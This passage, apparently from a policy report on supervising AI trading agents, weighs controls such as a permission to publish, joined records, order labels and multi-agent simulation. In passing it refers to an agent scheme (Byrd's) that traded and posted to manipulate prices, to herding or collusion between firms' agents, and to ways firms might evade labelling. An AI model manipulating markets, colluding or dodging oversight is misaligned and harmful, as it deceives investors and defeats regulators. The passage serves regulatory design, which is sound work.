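A separate permission to publish would require a firm to approve any system that can both trade and write to the public. This would be a small burden, since few trading agents need to post anything. The permission would have to cover the whole system, because trading and writing can be split between two programs, as they were in Byrd's scheme. It would be hard to enforce on private customers, who can connect a model to a brokerage account and a social network without telling either company. It would also do nothing about false signals that an agent sends through its orders.

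Joined records would store each post or order together with the agent's position, its contracts and everything it had just read. Storage would cost little for an agent that posts twice a minute. Connecting systems run by different departments and protecting customers' private information would cost more.

These records would still need careful interpretation. An honest analyst may own a share and praise it, so an owner's favourable posts are weak evidence of manipulation. Selling immediately after the posts is more suspicious. To measure how much the posts contribute to profits, the firm could let the agent publish only in randomly chosen hours and compare its profits in those hours with its profits in the others. If the average gain and the variation between hours matched those in Byrd's experiment, the firm would need at least 770 hours of trading in one stock, or nearly six months, to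 distinguish the gain from chance. An agent that traded 20 stocks could supply the data in about six days if the results for each stock were independent.

Labels for agent orders would build on existing European rules. EU trading venues already require firms to mark orders from algorithms, and firms' transaction reports must identify the algorithm behind an investment decision. A label for AI agents could add the model's version and the customer the agent acts for. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee has a similar aim, and that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction and what authority it had.

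Better tracing would also make the absence of known cases more informative. In the earlier example of 20 hidden cases, each with a 10% chance of detection, raising the chance of correct attribution from 10% to 80% would reduce the chance that none becomes known from 82% to 19%. But labels would not show why an agent traded, and a firm could avoid them by calling its agent ordinary software. Only brokers, exchanges and regulators should receive the labels, because manipulators could use public labels to find agents that are easy to mislead.

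Simulating many agents is the only one of the five controls designed to find herding or collusion that arises between firms. It is also the most expensive, because firms would have to share their agents, or accurate copies, with a supervisor. The choice of agents could determine the result. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues conclude from their fund experiment that an agent's architecture is itself a source of instability. A supervisor who simulated only Q-learning agents, or only language models, could prepare for the wrong crisis. The Bank's experiments will therefore be most useful if it includes several types of agent and checks the results against real trading.
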